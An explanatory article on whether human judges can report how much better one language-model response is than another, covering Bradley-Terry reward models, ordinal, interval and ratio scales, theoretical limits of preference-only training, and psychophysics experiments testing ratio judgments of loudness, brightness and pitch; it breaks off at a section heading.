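# Can human judges report how much better one response is than another?

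## Background on preference labels, reward models and measurement scales

A preference label records which of two language model responses a person judged to be better. Companies that build language models collect these labels in large numbers and train the models on them, so that later responses are closer to what people like. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people paid to compare or grade the responses are called annotators.

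Most labels record which response a person prefers, but not by how much. As Whitfill and Slocum point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), fixing a critical safety flaw on one prompt and adding a bit of polish on another each count as a single win. Preference strength is how much better a person takes one response to be than the other. Some developers ask for it, usually by offering grades such as "slightly better" and "much better", and an answer of this kind is a strength label. Asking is easy, but it is less clear whether people can give answers that support the calculations developers then make with them.

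### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard form of the training, which has three stages. First, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Next, that model writes several responses to each of many prompts (the text users type), and annotators compare them. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses get higher numbers from the reward model, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. The reward model replaces the annotators in this stage, including on prompts they never saw, so any distortion in its numbers directly affects what the language model learns. Production teams usually repeat the sequence,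 updating the comparisons and the reward model.

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual reason for asking people to compare answers instead of writing ideal ones, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But a comparison label is always relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, only less so than the other.

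Human judgment is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists automatic checks and rubrics. Automatic checks work for mathematics and code because a program can compare the answer with a known solution. With rubrics, an AI model marks a response against a list of explicit criteria. AI models also compare responses in place of human annotators, and according to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI preference data behind the latest models. Human labels matter most where there is nothing to check a response against. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. Its dataset contains more than 40,000 human comparisons made by over 6,400 annotators, and each comparison includes a strength label.

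### The Bradley-Terry formula

The annotator supplies a choice and the reward model has to supply a number, so something must connect the two. Nearly always it is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A and r(B) for the reward of response B, both to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

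An equivalent form is easier to put into words:

ln [ P(A over B) / P(B over A) ] = r(A) − r(B)

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A to B, which is assumed to equal the reward of A minus the reward of B. Equal rewards correspond to people choosing A 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time. This rises to about 88% for a gap of 2 and about 95% for a gap of 3.

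To train a reward model, developers work backwards from the recorded choices to rewards that make those choices probable. They do this by minimizing −ln P(winner over loser), summed over all the comparisons. If the model scores the losing response 1 point above the winner, that comparison adds 1.31 to the sum. It adds 0.69 if the scores are equal and 0.05 if the winner is 3 points ahead, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model has in the wrong order. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and cautions that the result is a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Only differences enter the formula, so a developer could add 100 to the reward of every response without changing any predicted choice. The formula also has no term for the strength of a preference. It was made for data that record only which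 response won, so a developer who knows that A won by a lot has to decide how to include that information.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

That decision depends on what kind of number a strength label is. The vocabulary for describing kinds of numbers comes from a dispute over whether human sensation can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question, and it debated for seven years. Its test case was a loudness scale that the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens had helped to build. One member held that any law relating the intensity of a sensation to the intensity of its stimulus was meaningless until somebody could say what it is to add sensations together. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the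 numbers leave their meaning intact.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries meaning, so applying any increasing function to them loses no information. The runners who finished first, second and third in a race could be numbered 1, 5 and 40, and a reader would still know who beat whom. A reader can't tell from the numbers whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

An interval scale allows fewer changes to its numbers, which may only all be multiplied by the same positive constant and shifted by another constant (x′ = ax + b). Temperature is a familiar example, since Fahrenheit is Celsius times 1.8 plus 32. It makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. But a rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C on both scales (in Fahrenheit, 36 degrees against 18).

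Measurements on a ratio scale, such as length, can be changed only by multiplying them all by the same positive constant, as when converting inches to feet. Zero means no length, and a plank twice as long as another is twice as long in any unit.

Differences between values on an interval scale can be compared as ratios, even though the values themselves cannot. Stevens gives the example of calendars, where one period of time can be twice as long as another, although the year 2000 is not double the year 1000 in any interesting sense. Preference strength is the difference in quality between two responses. If response quality lies on an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that one improvement is twice as large as another, but not that one response is twice as good as another.

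The type of scale also determines which statistics can be trusted. The item at the median stays at the median under any increasing transformation of the numbers, but an average is only trustworthy when the steps are equal. Stevens granted that psychologists average ordinal data all the time and often learn something from it, but said the results are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal. How unequal they are is an empirical question about the thing measured, which assigning numerals does not answer. Narens (1981) makes the more general point that anyone who assumes a type of scale for a variable is implicitly making empirical assumptions about that variable.

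### Forms that a strength report can take

There are several ways to ask how much better response A is than response B, and each requires different assumptions for the answer to be taken literally.

| Form of report | A possible answer | What face value requires |
|---|---|---|
| Graded category | "A is much better than B" | Gaps in quality have an order |
| Number for the difference | "A is better by 6 points out of 10" | Quality lies on an interval scale, and 0 points means no difference |
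| Ratio | "A is twice as good as B" | Quality lies on a ratio scale |
| Sum of money | "Going from B to A is worth $5" | Quality lies on an interval scale, and each dollar is worth the same |
| Choice between two gaps | "A beats B by more than C beats D" | Gaps in quality have an order |

Even the undemanding rows require more than a ranking of responses. An improvement from quality 1 to quality 3 is larger than one from 10 to 11. Squaring all the qualities preserves every ranking of responses, but the first improvement becomes 8 and the second becomes 21. So a person who can only rank responses, even perfectly, has no basis for saying that one is "much better" than another.

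Judges usually report how much better a response is by choosing from graded categories. Wang and colleagues gave their annotators six grades and no option for a tie. The grades were coded from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with −1 and 1 meaning slightly better. Lambert describes a five-point version with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point version from early work at Anthropic, where the ratings were reduced to a win or loss before being given to the reward model. The numeric codes are only a convenience, but Wang and colleagues do arithmetic with them. To get one label per comparison, they average the three annotations that agree best and round the result. If two annotators choose "slightly better" (1) and a third chooses "much better" (3), the average is 1.67, which rounds to 2, so the dataset records "better", a grade that none of them chose.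 The median would have been "slightly better". Which summary is fairer depends on the true size of the steps between grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, treating the grades only as ordered and using the training data to determine where one ends and the next begins.

Annotators can state directly how much better one response is than another, or they can rate each response alone, say from 1 to 5, and a developer can subtract the ratings. The resulting differences are comparable only if the step from 4 to 5 equals the step from 1 to 2. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, doubt that people use a scale this consistently, since annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores.

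Ratio judgments, such as "twice as good", are the most demanding kind. Psychologists have collected them for loudness and brightness through magnitude estimation, in which people assign numbers meant to be proportional to what they perceive. Ratios require a zero point, and it is hard to say what zero quality would be for text. An empty response could serve as zero, but dangerous advice is worse than no response, so its quality would have to be negative, and "twice as good" has no clear meaning for negative values.

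Whitfill and Slocum prefer dollar amounts to ordinary rating scales because five dollars is five times one dollar, whereas a response rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. But an improvement valued at five dollars is five times as large as one valued at one dollar only if a person's fifth dollar is worth as much to them as the first. Whitfill and Slocum assume this explicitly, and it seems a mild assumption for small sums. Whether the annotator's stated sum tracks the improvement at all is a harder question.

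The last form uses no numbers. Chittepu and colleagues propose showing an annotator two finished comparisons, A over B and C over D, possibly from different prompts, and asking which preference is stronger. The answer translates into r(A) − r(B) > r(C) − r(D) or the reverse. Annotators don't have to decide where "much better" begins, which removes one source of disagreement between them. Chittepu and colleagues call the question cognitively natural, and it may be, but the answers in their main experiments came from scores that AI models had given or from an AI annotator, so those experiments are not evidence about people.

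### Reliability and scale validity

A developer evaluating strength labels will probably first check their reliability, which is whether asking again gives the same answer. The developer can ask the same person later (repeat consistency) or ask different people (agreement). Scale validity is a separate property, which is whether the arithmetic later applied to the numbers is meaningful.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose the quality of a response depends only on how many minutes of work it saves the user. To choose between models X and Y, a developer tries both on three prompts. X's response saves 4 minutes more than Y's on the first prompt and 5 minutes more on the second, but Y's saves 30 minutes more on the third. An annotator with excellent judgment labels each pair, using "slightly better" for a difference of under 3 minutes, "better" for 3 to 10 minutes,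 and "much better" for anything above that. The annotator therefore labels X "better" twice and Y "much better" once, and would give the same labels if shown the same pairs every month for a year.

The developer codes the grades as 1, 2 and 3 and adds them up. X gets 4 points and Y gets 3, so the developer picks X, even though Y saved 30 minutes and X saved only 9. The developer could not have detected this from the labels, because savings of 9, 9 and 11 minutes would have produced the same labels and made X the right choice. Codes of 1, 2 and 10 would fit the annotator's answers equally well and would favor Y. The answers are perfectly repeatable but still only ordinal. Psychologists call the annotator's private rule about 3 and 10 minutes a judgment function, the rule by which a person turns an inner impression into a stated number or category. The person who collects the answers cannot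 see this rule.

A second annotator might instead guess the minutes directly and miss by up to ten in either direction, differently each time. These guesses are unreliable, but if they are too high as often as they are too low, the average of many will be close to the true value, and such averages can legitimately be added. Collecting more labels reduces this kind of noise but doesn't correct unequal steps in a scale.

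Real data show the same separation, though less cleanly. Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 on weighted kappa, a statistic on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The figure is partly a result of filtering, because they had already discarded outlying annotations and dropped pairs on which the remaining three differed by more than two points. The statistic also penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the codes, which treats the steps as equal. Despite the high agreement, two groups of annotators used the grades differently. Annotators from the vendor Scale AI, who handled the general, science and coding prompts, mostly gave "better" in one direction or the other, with peaks near −2 and 2. Annotators from a second vendor, Translated, who handled the multilingual prompts, clustered around 0. Agreement was high within both groups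 (about 0.9 and 0.86). Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, toward stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses were closer in quality. "Better" means something different in the two parts of the dataset only if the first explanation is right, and the agreement figures are equally compatible with both.

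## What the scale of a learned reward leaves undetermined

A reward model trained only on which response people chose still assigns a reward gap to every pair of responses. The Bradley-Terry model sets this gap equal to the log-odds of choosing one response over the other, so the gap depends on how often people choose each. If 75% of choices favor A over B, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's reward is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's.

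| Share of choices for A | Odds | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| 100% | no finite odds | no finite gap |

As a preference nears certainty, the same increase in the reward gap corresponds to a smaller increase in probability. Going from 50% to 75% adds 1.10 to the gap, and so does going from 99% to about 99.7%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that training therefore encourages a slight increase in a nearly certain preference as much as a large increase around 50%, which may not be what the developer wants.

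The difference in quality that one point of reward represents depends on how noisy the annotators' choices are. Suppose two groups of annotators agree on how good responses A and B are. The first group reads carefully and picks A 95% of the time, while the second hurries and picks A 75% of the time. A reward model trained on the careful group's choices puts A ahead by 2.94 points, and one trained on the hurried group's choices puts A ahead by 1.10. If haste shrinks the log-odds of every comparison by the same factor, the two reward models differ only in scale.

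### One label per pair

These percentages are mostly hypothetical, because developers seldom repeat a comparison often enough to measure them. Whitfill and Slocum note that real datasets typically contain only one label for each pair of responses, and a single label always looks like 100% agreement. A few more labels don't help much. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all pick A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

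Fitting such data one pair at a time would make every gap infinite. The gaps stay finite because a single set of parameters scores every response, and because developers usually keep the reward model from fitting its data exactly. The gap for any one pair therefore depends largely on other pairs that resemble it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which one response cites a source and the other doesn't, and the response with the source wins 750 times. A reward model that learns only this difference will score the response with the source about 1.10 higher in every pair, whether the source hardly matters or matters a great deal.

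Filling in gaps this way can get the order wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a reward model that adds up weighted features of a response can score one response higher even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the most common kinds of comparison largely determine the fit. Annotators are rarely unanimous in practice, but unanimity is the clearest signal they can give.

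The scale of a learned reward also depends on how developers assemble the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that when real choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, training finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to them, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. They also analyze the case where developers draw winners and losers independently, for instance by pairing a good generator's output with a bad one's. A response's score is then the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs among winners than among losers. If the good generator writes a response 20 times as often as the bad one does, the response's score is ln 20, or about 3.0, regardless of how strongly anyone prefers it.

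Even when developers have several opinions on a pair of responses, many prominent training efforts keep only the majority vote and treat disagreement as noise, according to Halpern and colleagues. A 51% preference and a 99% preference then enter training as the same label.

### Four parts of the scale problem

How much this matters depends on what happens to the rewards next. In the last stage of training, the developer maximizes the average reward minus the penalty for drift, which is a weight λ times the KL divergence (a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they began). For a model that can set its probabilities on each prompt freely, the solution has a simple form:

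new probability of a response ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / λ)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write A or B. With a reward gap of 1.10 and λ = 1, the new model writes A three times as often as B.

Developers don't need strength labels to set the overall unit of reward, because tuning λ compensates for it. If the model writes A three times as often as B, doubling every reward raises that ratio to nine, and doubling λ as well returns it to three. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that a penalty on drift is equivalent to a cap on drift, and under a cap the unit makes no difference.

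A constant added to every reward on one prompt also cancels when responses to that prompt are compared. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their choices can't show whether the answers to one prompt are better overall than the answers to another. The constant raises every candidate model's total by the same amount, since every model has to answer that prompt. But it would matter to a developer who looked for a model's worst answers by listing the lowest rewards, because the list might only show which prompts have the lowest constants. Strength labels can't determine the constant either, because they also describe differences between responses to one prompt.

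The relative size of gaps across prompts does affect the result. The same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, and the penalty applies to drift on every prompt, so training gives up some improvements to get others. Suppose the gap is 2 on a medical prompt and 1 on a poetry prompt, and training can shift the model's probabilities by 10 percentage points toward the better response on only one of them. The shift will occur on the medical prompt. If the poetry gap were 3, it would occur on the poetry prompt, even though the better response to each prompt is the same. No value of λ corrects this, because the same λ applies to both prompts.

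Order alone would be enough if nothing forced such trade-offs. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) confirms that with no penalty and a model that always gives the same answer to a prompt, any two reward functions that agree on order lead to the same result. With a penalty, they generally lead to different results. A strength label could supply the missing information, provided "much better" means about as much on a medical prompt as on a poetry prompt.

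A change in the reward's unit is harmless when it applies equally to all prompts, but noise can make it uneven and therefore harmful. Annotators may well be less consistent on medical prompts than on spelling, because medical errors are harder to spot. The learned reward gaps then shrink for medical prompts but not for spelling, and a single λ cannot restore the balance.

The remaining problem is saturation. When everyone prefers A to B, the formula gives an infinite reward gap, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the ideal model under that formula never writes B, however heavy the penalty. The penalty therefore stops working where people agree most. Real reward models give a finite gap, but its size depends partly on when the developer ended training and how strongly they restrained it.

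Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose maximizing the probability of being preferred instead of its log-odds. This keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the penalty works again. But if everybody notices both a typo and a fatal error, correcting either one earns the same maximum value of 1. Strength labels could distinguish the two corrections.

### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum formalize the problem of trade-offs as a theorem. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models, rather than single responses, satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility theory. Under these axioms, the developer can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive and have no sudden jumps, and mixing both models with the same third model never reverses a preference. Any such preference amounts to ranking models by their total reward across prompts.

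A companion theorem settles how much freedom is left in those rewards. Two reward functions r₁ and r₂ represent the same preferences over models exactly when

r₁(x, y) = a · r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0

where x is a prompt and y a response. There is one multiplier a for all prompts and a free constant b for each prompt. The reason is that a model's total reward is an average over the responses it might give, and the only increasing functions that preserve averages are straight lines. Any other change to the rewards, such as tripling the gaps on one prompt and leaving the rest alone, describes a developer who wants something different.

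The main theorem is that no training method that uses only labels of which response is better can return the developer's preferred model in every case. The proof needs two prompts. Models 1 and 2 behave identically except that model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 gives the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answer is better each time, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. They would label every pair of responses the same way, so however many labels they provide, the training method gets identical data from both and returns the same model to both. At least one of them therefore gets the wrong model.

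Whitfill and Slocum give an example like the earlier one about minutes saved, but far more lopsided. Model B wins on two prompts because of its style, which is worth 0.2 each time, but model A wins on a third by avoiding a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100.

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for trade-offs in a real training run. The run used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They tracked the loss on 100 held-out prompts. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start. They conclude that training makes trade-offs without any data on how to make them.

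The 27% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In DPO, every pair starts with the same loss, about 0.69, because training has not yet changed the model. A pair's loss ends above 0.69 exactly when training has raised the probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one. So the 27% is an ordinary error rate, and the trained model agreed with the other 73% of the held-out labels. Some of the errors may be real tradeoffs, in which improving on other prompts made the model worse on these. Others may come from labels that most people would disagree with, and even a perfectly trained model would end with a higher loss on those pairs.

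### Whether noise can stand in for strength

The theorem assumes that the better response wins every time. Real people are inconsistent, and under the Bradley-Terry model, how often they pick the better response indicates how much better it is. One developer in the proof might pick the better response 99% of the time on the first prompt and 75% on the second, while the other might do the reverse. Their data would then differ, so the proof would no longer work.

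Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, make this precise for agents that act over many steps. They ask which reward functions would produce exactly the same data and so could not be told apart by any amount of it. When people compare stretches of behavior without error, the comparisons may reveal only the order of the rewards and which of them are zero. If people instead make errors as the Bradley-Terry model describes, more often when the two options are closer in value, unlimited comparisons also reveal the sizes of the differences. Skalse and colleagues caution that this advantage of noisy data over error-free data relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times.

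The dispute is therefore about whether how often people choose an improved answer measures how important the improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum argue that it doesn't, and compare an answer that removes an obvious spelling mistake with one that removes dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The model also seems likely to rate some minor improvements above important ones. If a wrong drug dose is hard to notice and only 60% of annotators choose the answer with the right dose, the reward gap is 0.41. A spelling correction that 99% of them choose gets a gap of 4.60, about eleven times as large.

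In these cases, choice frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better. The objection is weaker for matters of taste, where someone who only slightly prefers one story to another may well waver between them.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, also doubt that noise tracks strength consistently. They add that even if it does, the developer has to know the exact relationship in advance, which for the most part nobody can verify, and that some plausible relationships don't help. Suppose people choose A with probability u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)), where u is how much a response is worth. This is also a Bradley-Terry model, with the worth of a response in place of e to the power of its reward. If A is worth 0.9 and B is worth 0.3, people choose A 75% of the time. The same is true if the values are 0.09 and 0.03, although the improvement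 is a tenth as large. Under this rule, choice frequencies reveal the ratio of values within a prompt but not which prompts matter more.

Skalse and colleagues also consider choices between gambles, which can reveal relative gaps even when people make no errors. Suppose people value gambles by their average reward. If someone takes an even chance of A or C over a certain B, the gain from B to A must exceed the loss from B to C. Such choices determine rewards up to one multiplier and a constant.

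### How much a developer can lose

The impossibility theorem only shows that choices sometimes lead to the wrong model, and the wrong model might be nearly as good as the right one. Recent work measures the loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best available model's average value to that of the model that training produces, where a ratio of 1 means no loss.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to Whitfill and Slocum's setting, with one set of values and error-free choices. They picture a trained model as a collection of strategies plus a rule for deciding which strategy to use on which prompt. The rule can't be perfect, because there are far more prompts than the model can tell apart. In a small example that follows theirs, with numbers filled in, the model has to use one strategy for three prompts:

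| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 |

Strategy C is the best overall, but it doesn't come first on any prompt. With enough data and a flexible enough reward model, standard reward training ranks responses by how often they win against the others, so it puts A first with four wins, ahead of C with three and B with two. If an annotator had called A "slightly better" than C on the first two prompts and C "much better" than A on the third, those labels would have favored C.

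Zhao and colleagues prove that every method based on choices alone has bad cases like this one, and that the worst-case loss grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. The result holds even if the values on each prompt must add up to 1, so the problem does not depend on extreme cases like a medical error worth 100.

They suggest that backtracking, where a model stops to recheck its reasoning, is a strategy of this kind. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. Because both answers were correct, the comparison covered only cases where backtracking had nothing left to fix. The annotator was also an AI model, so the result only suggests what human judges would prefer.

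Disagreement between users causes a separate loss of information, which Bradley-Terry noise does not remove. Gölz and colleagues note that many choices by one person would reveal that person's values up to a constant. Developers instead pool a few choices from each of many people. Suppose 20% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the first group might choose A 99.3% of the time and the second group might choose B 62% of the time. A then wins 50% of all comparisons, although its average value is 0.20 and B's is 0.08. This happens because the first group's preference is ten times as strong as the second's but moves its choice frequency only about four times as far from 50%.

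Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, no method can avoid some loss of this kind. At the noise level in this example, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.5, and this limit rises as people choose more consistently.

Strength labels would break the tie if the users' answers reflected the difference between 1 and 0.1. There are other ways to handle disagreement. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each annotator are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth let a model treat different groups of users differently in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026). Their guarantee approaches a distortion of 1 for a group whose members have similar preferences and share a favorite response.

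Zhao and colleagues offer two remedies for a developer with a single set of values. One is to tell annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better, which works only where a coarse notion of success is enough. The more promising one is to add a little information about the strength of preferences to a large number of ordinary choices, for example by having annotators flag especially poor responses or state the size of particular preferences. A theorem from voting theory implies that the number of questions about strength needs to grow only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies to keep the distortion below a fixed limit. The theorem assumes that the answers are the true values, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to design questions that would get them.

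## Whether "twice as much" can be taken literally

A developer who wants to know the true size of an improvement could ask judges how many times better one response is than another. Psychologists have asked people such questions about sounds and lights for more than a century. Since the 1990s, they have also been able to test whether an answer of "twice" can be taken as a literal doubling.

### Stevens's methods and the power law

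S. S. Stevens, who distinguished ordinal, interval and ratio scales, also did much to make ratio questions popular. In *Problems and Methods of Psychophysics*, Stevens (1958) listed four methods for constructing a ratio scale. In magnitude estimation, a person who gives the first tone a 10 should give 20 to a tone that seems twice as loud. In magnitude production, the experimenter names a number and the person adjusts a tone to match it. The other two methods use pairs of tones. In ratio estimation, the person says how many times as loud the second tone is as the first. In ratio production, the person turns up the second tone until it seems, say, three times as loud as the first. Later researchers usually call ratio production "magnitude production" as well, and most of the experiments below used it.

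Stevens concluded that for loudness, brightness, heaviness and similar qualities, "equal stimulus ratios produce equal sensation ratios". If making a faint sound ten times as powerful doubles its loudness, then making a strong sound ten times as powerful doubles its loudness too. A power function has this property:

sensation = a × (stimulus)^b

The exponent b depends on the sense. It is about 1/3 for the brightness of a patch of light seen in the dark, so the light must become eight times as intense to look twice as bright. For electric shock it is about 3.5, so 22% more current doubles the sensation.

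Psychologists checked these exponents by having people match one sense to another. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021) explain the reasoning in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*. If loudness and brightness both follow power functions, and people turn up a sound until it seems as loud as a light is bright, the matches should also follow a power function, with an exponent equal to the ratio of the other two. The few direct tests found this. But if everyone reported the square of what they perceived, both exponents would double and their ratio would stay the same, so the matches would fit the prediction just as well.

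Stevens therefore still relied on two assumptions. The first is that people asked to judge ratios of sensation do so on a ratio scale. The second is that their number words can be taken literally, so that "three" means a factor of 3. Ellermeier and Kattner (2026), in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*, call these assumptions largely implicit and often untested.

### Narens's two tests

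In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens showed how to test the assumptions separately. A listener hears a quiet tone, adjusts a second tone to be twice as loud, and later adjusts a third to be three times as loud as the second. On other trials the listener triples first and then doubles. Narens's commutativity condition holds if both orders end at the same level. Multiplicativity holds if the listener also reaches that level when asked to make the first tone six times as loud in a single step.

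Here are three invented listeners who all start at 40 decibels (dB). For simplicity, suppose that loudness doubles with every 10 dB.

| Listener | Double, then triple | Triple, then double | Six times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50, then 66 dB | 56, then 66 dB | 66 dB |
| Ben | 53, then 73 dB | 60, then 73 dB | 66 dB |
| Cleo | 50, then 66 dB | 56, then 61 dB | 66 dB |

Ana uses the words literally and passes both tests. When Ben is told "twice", he makes the tone 2.5 times as loud, and when he is told "three times", he makes it 4 times as loud. Following both instructions in either order makes the tone 10 times as loud, so he passes on commutativity. He fails on multiplicativity because he makes the tone only 6 times as loud when he is told "six times". Cleo grows cautious as the sound gets louder, so her "twice" is a step of 10 dB from a quiet tone but only 5 dB from a louder one. She fails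 on commutativity, and no single factor describes what she means by "twice".

A formula covers the first two listeners:

loudness of the new tone = f(number word) × loudness of the old tone

Here f converts the number a listener states into the inner factor it stands for. Commutativity requires f(2) × f(3) = f(3) × f(2), which is true for any f, but multiplicativity requires f(2) × f(3) = f(6), which is true only for some. Narens proved that if commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions, the listener's sensations can be represented on a ratio scale. An experimenter can take the number words literally only if multiplicativity also holds.

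Passing these two tests doesn't show that listeners take the numbers literally. A listener for whom "twice" meant fourfold, "three times" ninefold and "six times" thirty-six-fold would satisfy multiplicativity, because squaring preserves products. A listener who added a fixed amount of sensation for each number word would satisfy commutativity, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. Some psychologists suspect that people compare only by difference.

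### Loudness, brightness, size, duration and pitch

Psychologists at the University of Regensburg published the first test in 2000, using loudness. Ten people, including the two experimenters, adjusted a tone until it seemed two, three, five, six or seven times as loud as a standard. They also tripled their earlier doublings and doubled their earlier triplings. Each person made every kind of adjustment 15 times from each of two starting levels. Commutativity held in 17 of the 19 tests, where a test is one person at one starting level. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17.

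The failures were large. When participants doubled and tripled the loudness in succession, they ended on average about 5 dB above the level they set for "six times as loud", and 3.5 to 4 dB above the level for "seven times as loud". To check whether the error from an extra adjustment explained the gap, two participants first matched the standard and then made the result six times as loud. They still ended below the level they reached by doubling and tripling.

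A parallel experiment on the brightness of circles gave similar results. Eight of 11 people passed on commutativity, but 9 of the 10 assessed for multiplicativity failed. Later experiments on circle size and tone duration fit the same pattern, according to Ellermeier and Kattner. So for these senses, "twice" seems to mean roughly the same factor to a person each time, but that factor isn't reliably 2.

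Pitch is the exception. In *Fractionation of pitch intervals*, Kattner and Ellermeier (2014) played 21 people two tones that formed a musical interval, followed by a second interval with an adjustable upper tone. Participants set the second interval to a third, a half or two-thirds of the first. They also set it to half of an interval they had earlier set to two-thirds, and to two-thirds of one they had earlier set to a half, both of which should give a third of the original. Commutativity failed in 8 of 42 tests and multiplicativity in only 12. People without musical training satisfied multiplicativity about as often as those with it, so musicians' practice at dividing an octave into equal steps does not seem to explain the result.

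Most of the untrained listeners passed while apparently ignoring the lower tone of the interval they were asked to divide. That interval was either 12 or 17 semitones, with the same upper tone and a different lower one. Only 2 of the 11 untrained listeners set reliably different frequencies for the two intervals. The others produced fractions that were consistent with each other, but they seem to have attended to the upper tone and divided some interval of their own instead of the one they were given.

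The tests are also easier to pass when a listener works carelessly, because passing only requires that the experimenter find no reliable difference between two sets of adjustments. The musicians accounted for six of the eight commutativity failures, although the typical discrepancy was only 6 Hz. Kattner and Ellermeier suggest that the musicians' adjustments were precise enough for small discrepancies to show up.

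### Matching sound to light

Comparing improvements of different kinds, such as a factual correction and a better joke, may be more like comparing sensations from two senses than comparing two tones. Ellermeier and colleagues ran the first experiment to test Narens's conditions across senses. They showed 20 people a gray square on a screen, played a burst of noise, and asked them, for example, to make the sound seem twice as intense as the square was bright. On later trials participants adjusted the light relative to the sound, so each chain of adjustments began and ended in the same sense. Each person made 168 adjustments.

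Commutativity failed in 7 of 40 tests, where about 4 failures would be expected by chance at the threshold used. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40, and only six participants had no failures. The failures also tended to go the opposite way from those in the loudness experiment. For about three-quarters of the participants, a match followed by "six times" produced a higher setting than doubling and tripling did. A developer could not correct for people's use of "six" with a formula estimated once, because the word led to settings that were too low in one task and too high in another.

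Ellermeier and colleagues considered whether expecting very intense stimuli had dulled people's responses, making them turn the intensity up further to reach "six times". They would have expected this to affect sound more than light, since participants knew that a computer screen's brightness is limited, but the patterns for sound and light were nearly the same.

Ellermeier and Kattner then compared chains across the two senses with chains within one sense, in the same people. Thirteen participants, one of them Ellermeier, made 240 adjustments each. Commutativity failed in 2 of 26 tests within a sense and in 9 of 26 across senses. In a second analysis of the tests across senses, the data made commutativity more than three times as likely as a violation in only 6 of the 26. They favored a violation that strongly in 3 and favored neither that strongly in the other 17.

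A second comparison gave a clearer answer. If people use one inner scale and keep the same starting point on it, doubling and tripling from the same sound should lead to the same final level whether the middle step is another sound or a light. But the same person's two routes ended at reliably different levels in 18 of 26 tests when the final step was a sound, and in 10 of 26 when it was a light. The route through light ended at a sound that was on average 3.6 dB quieter when participants doubled first and 5.7 dB quieter when they tripled first.

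### Heller's shifting reference points

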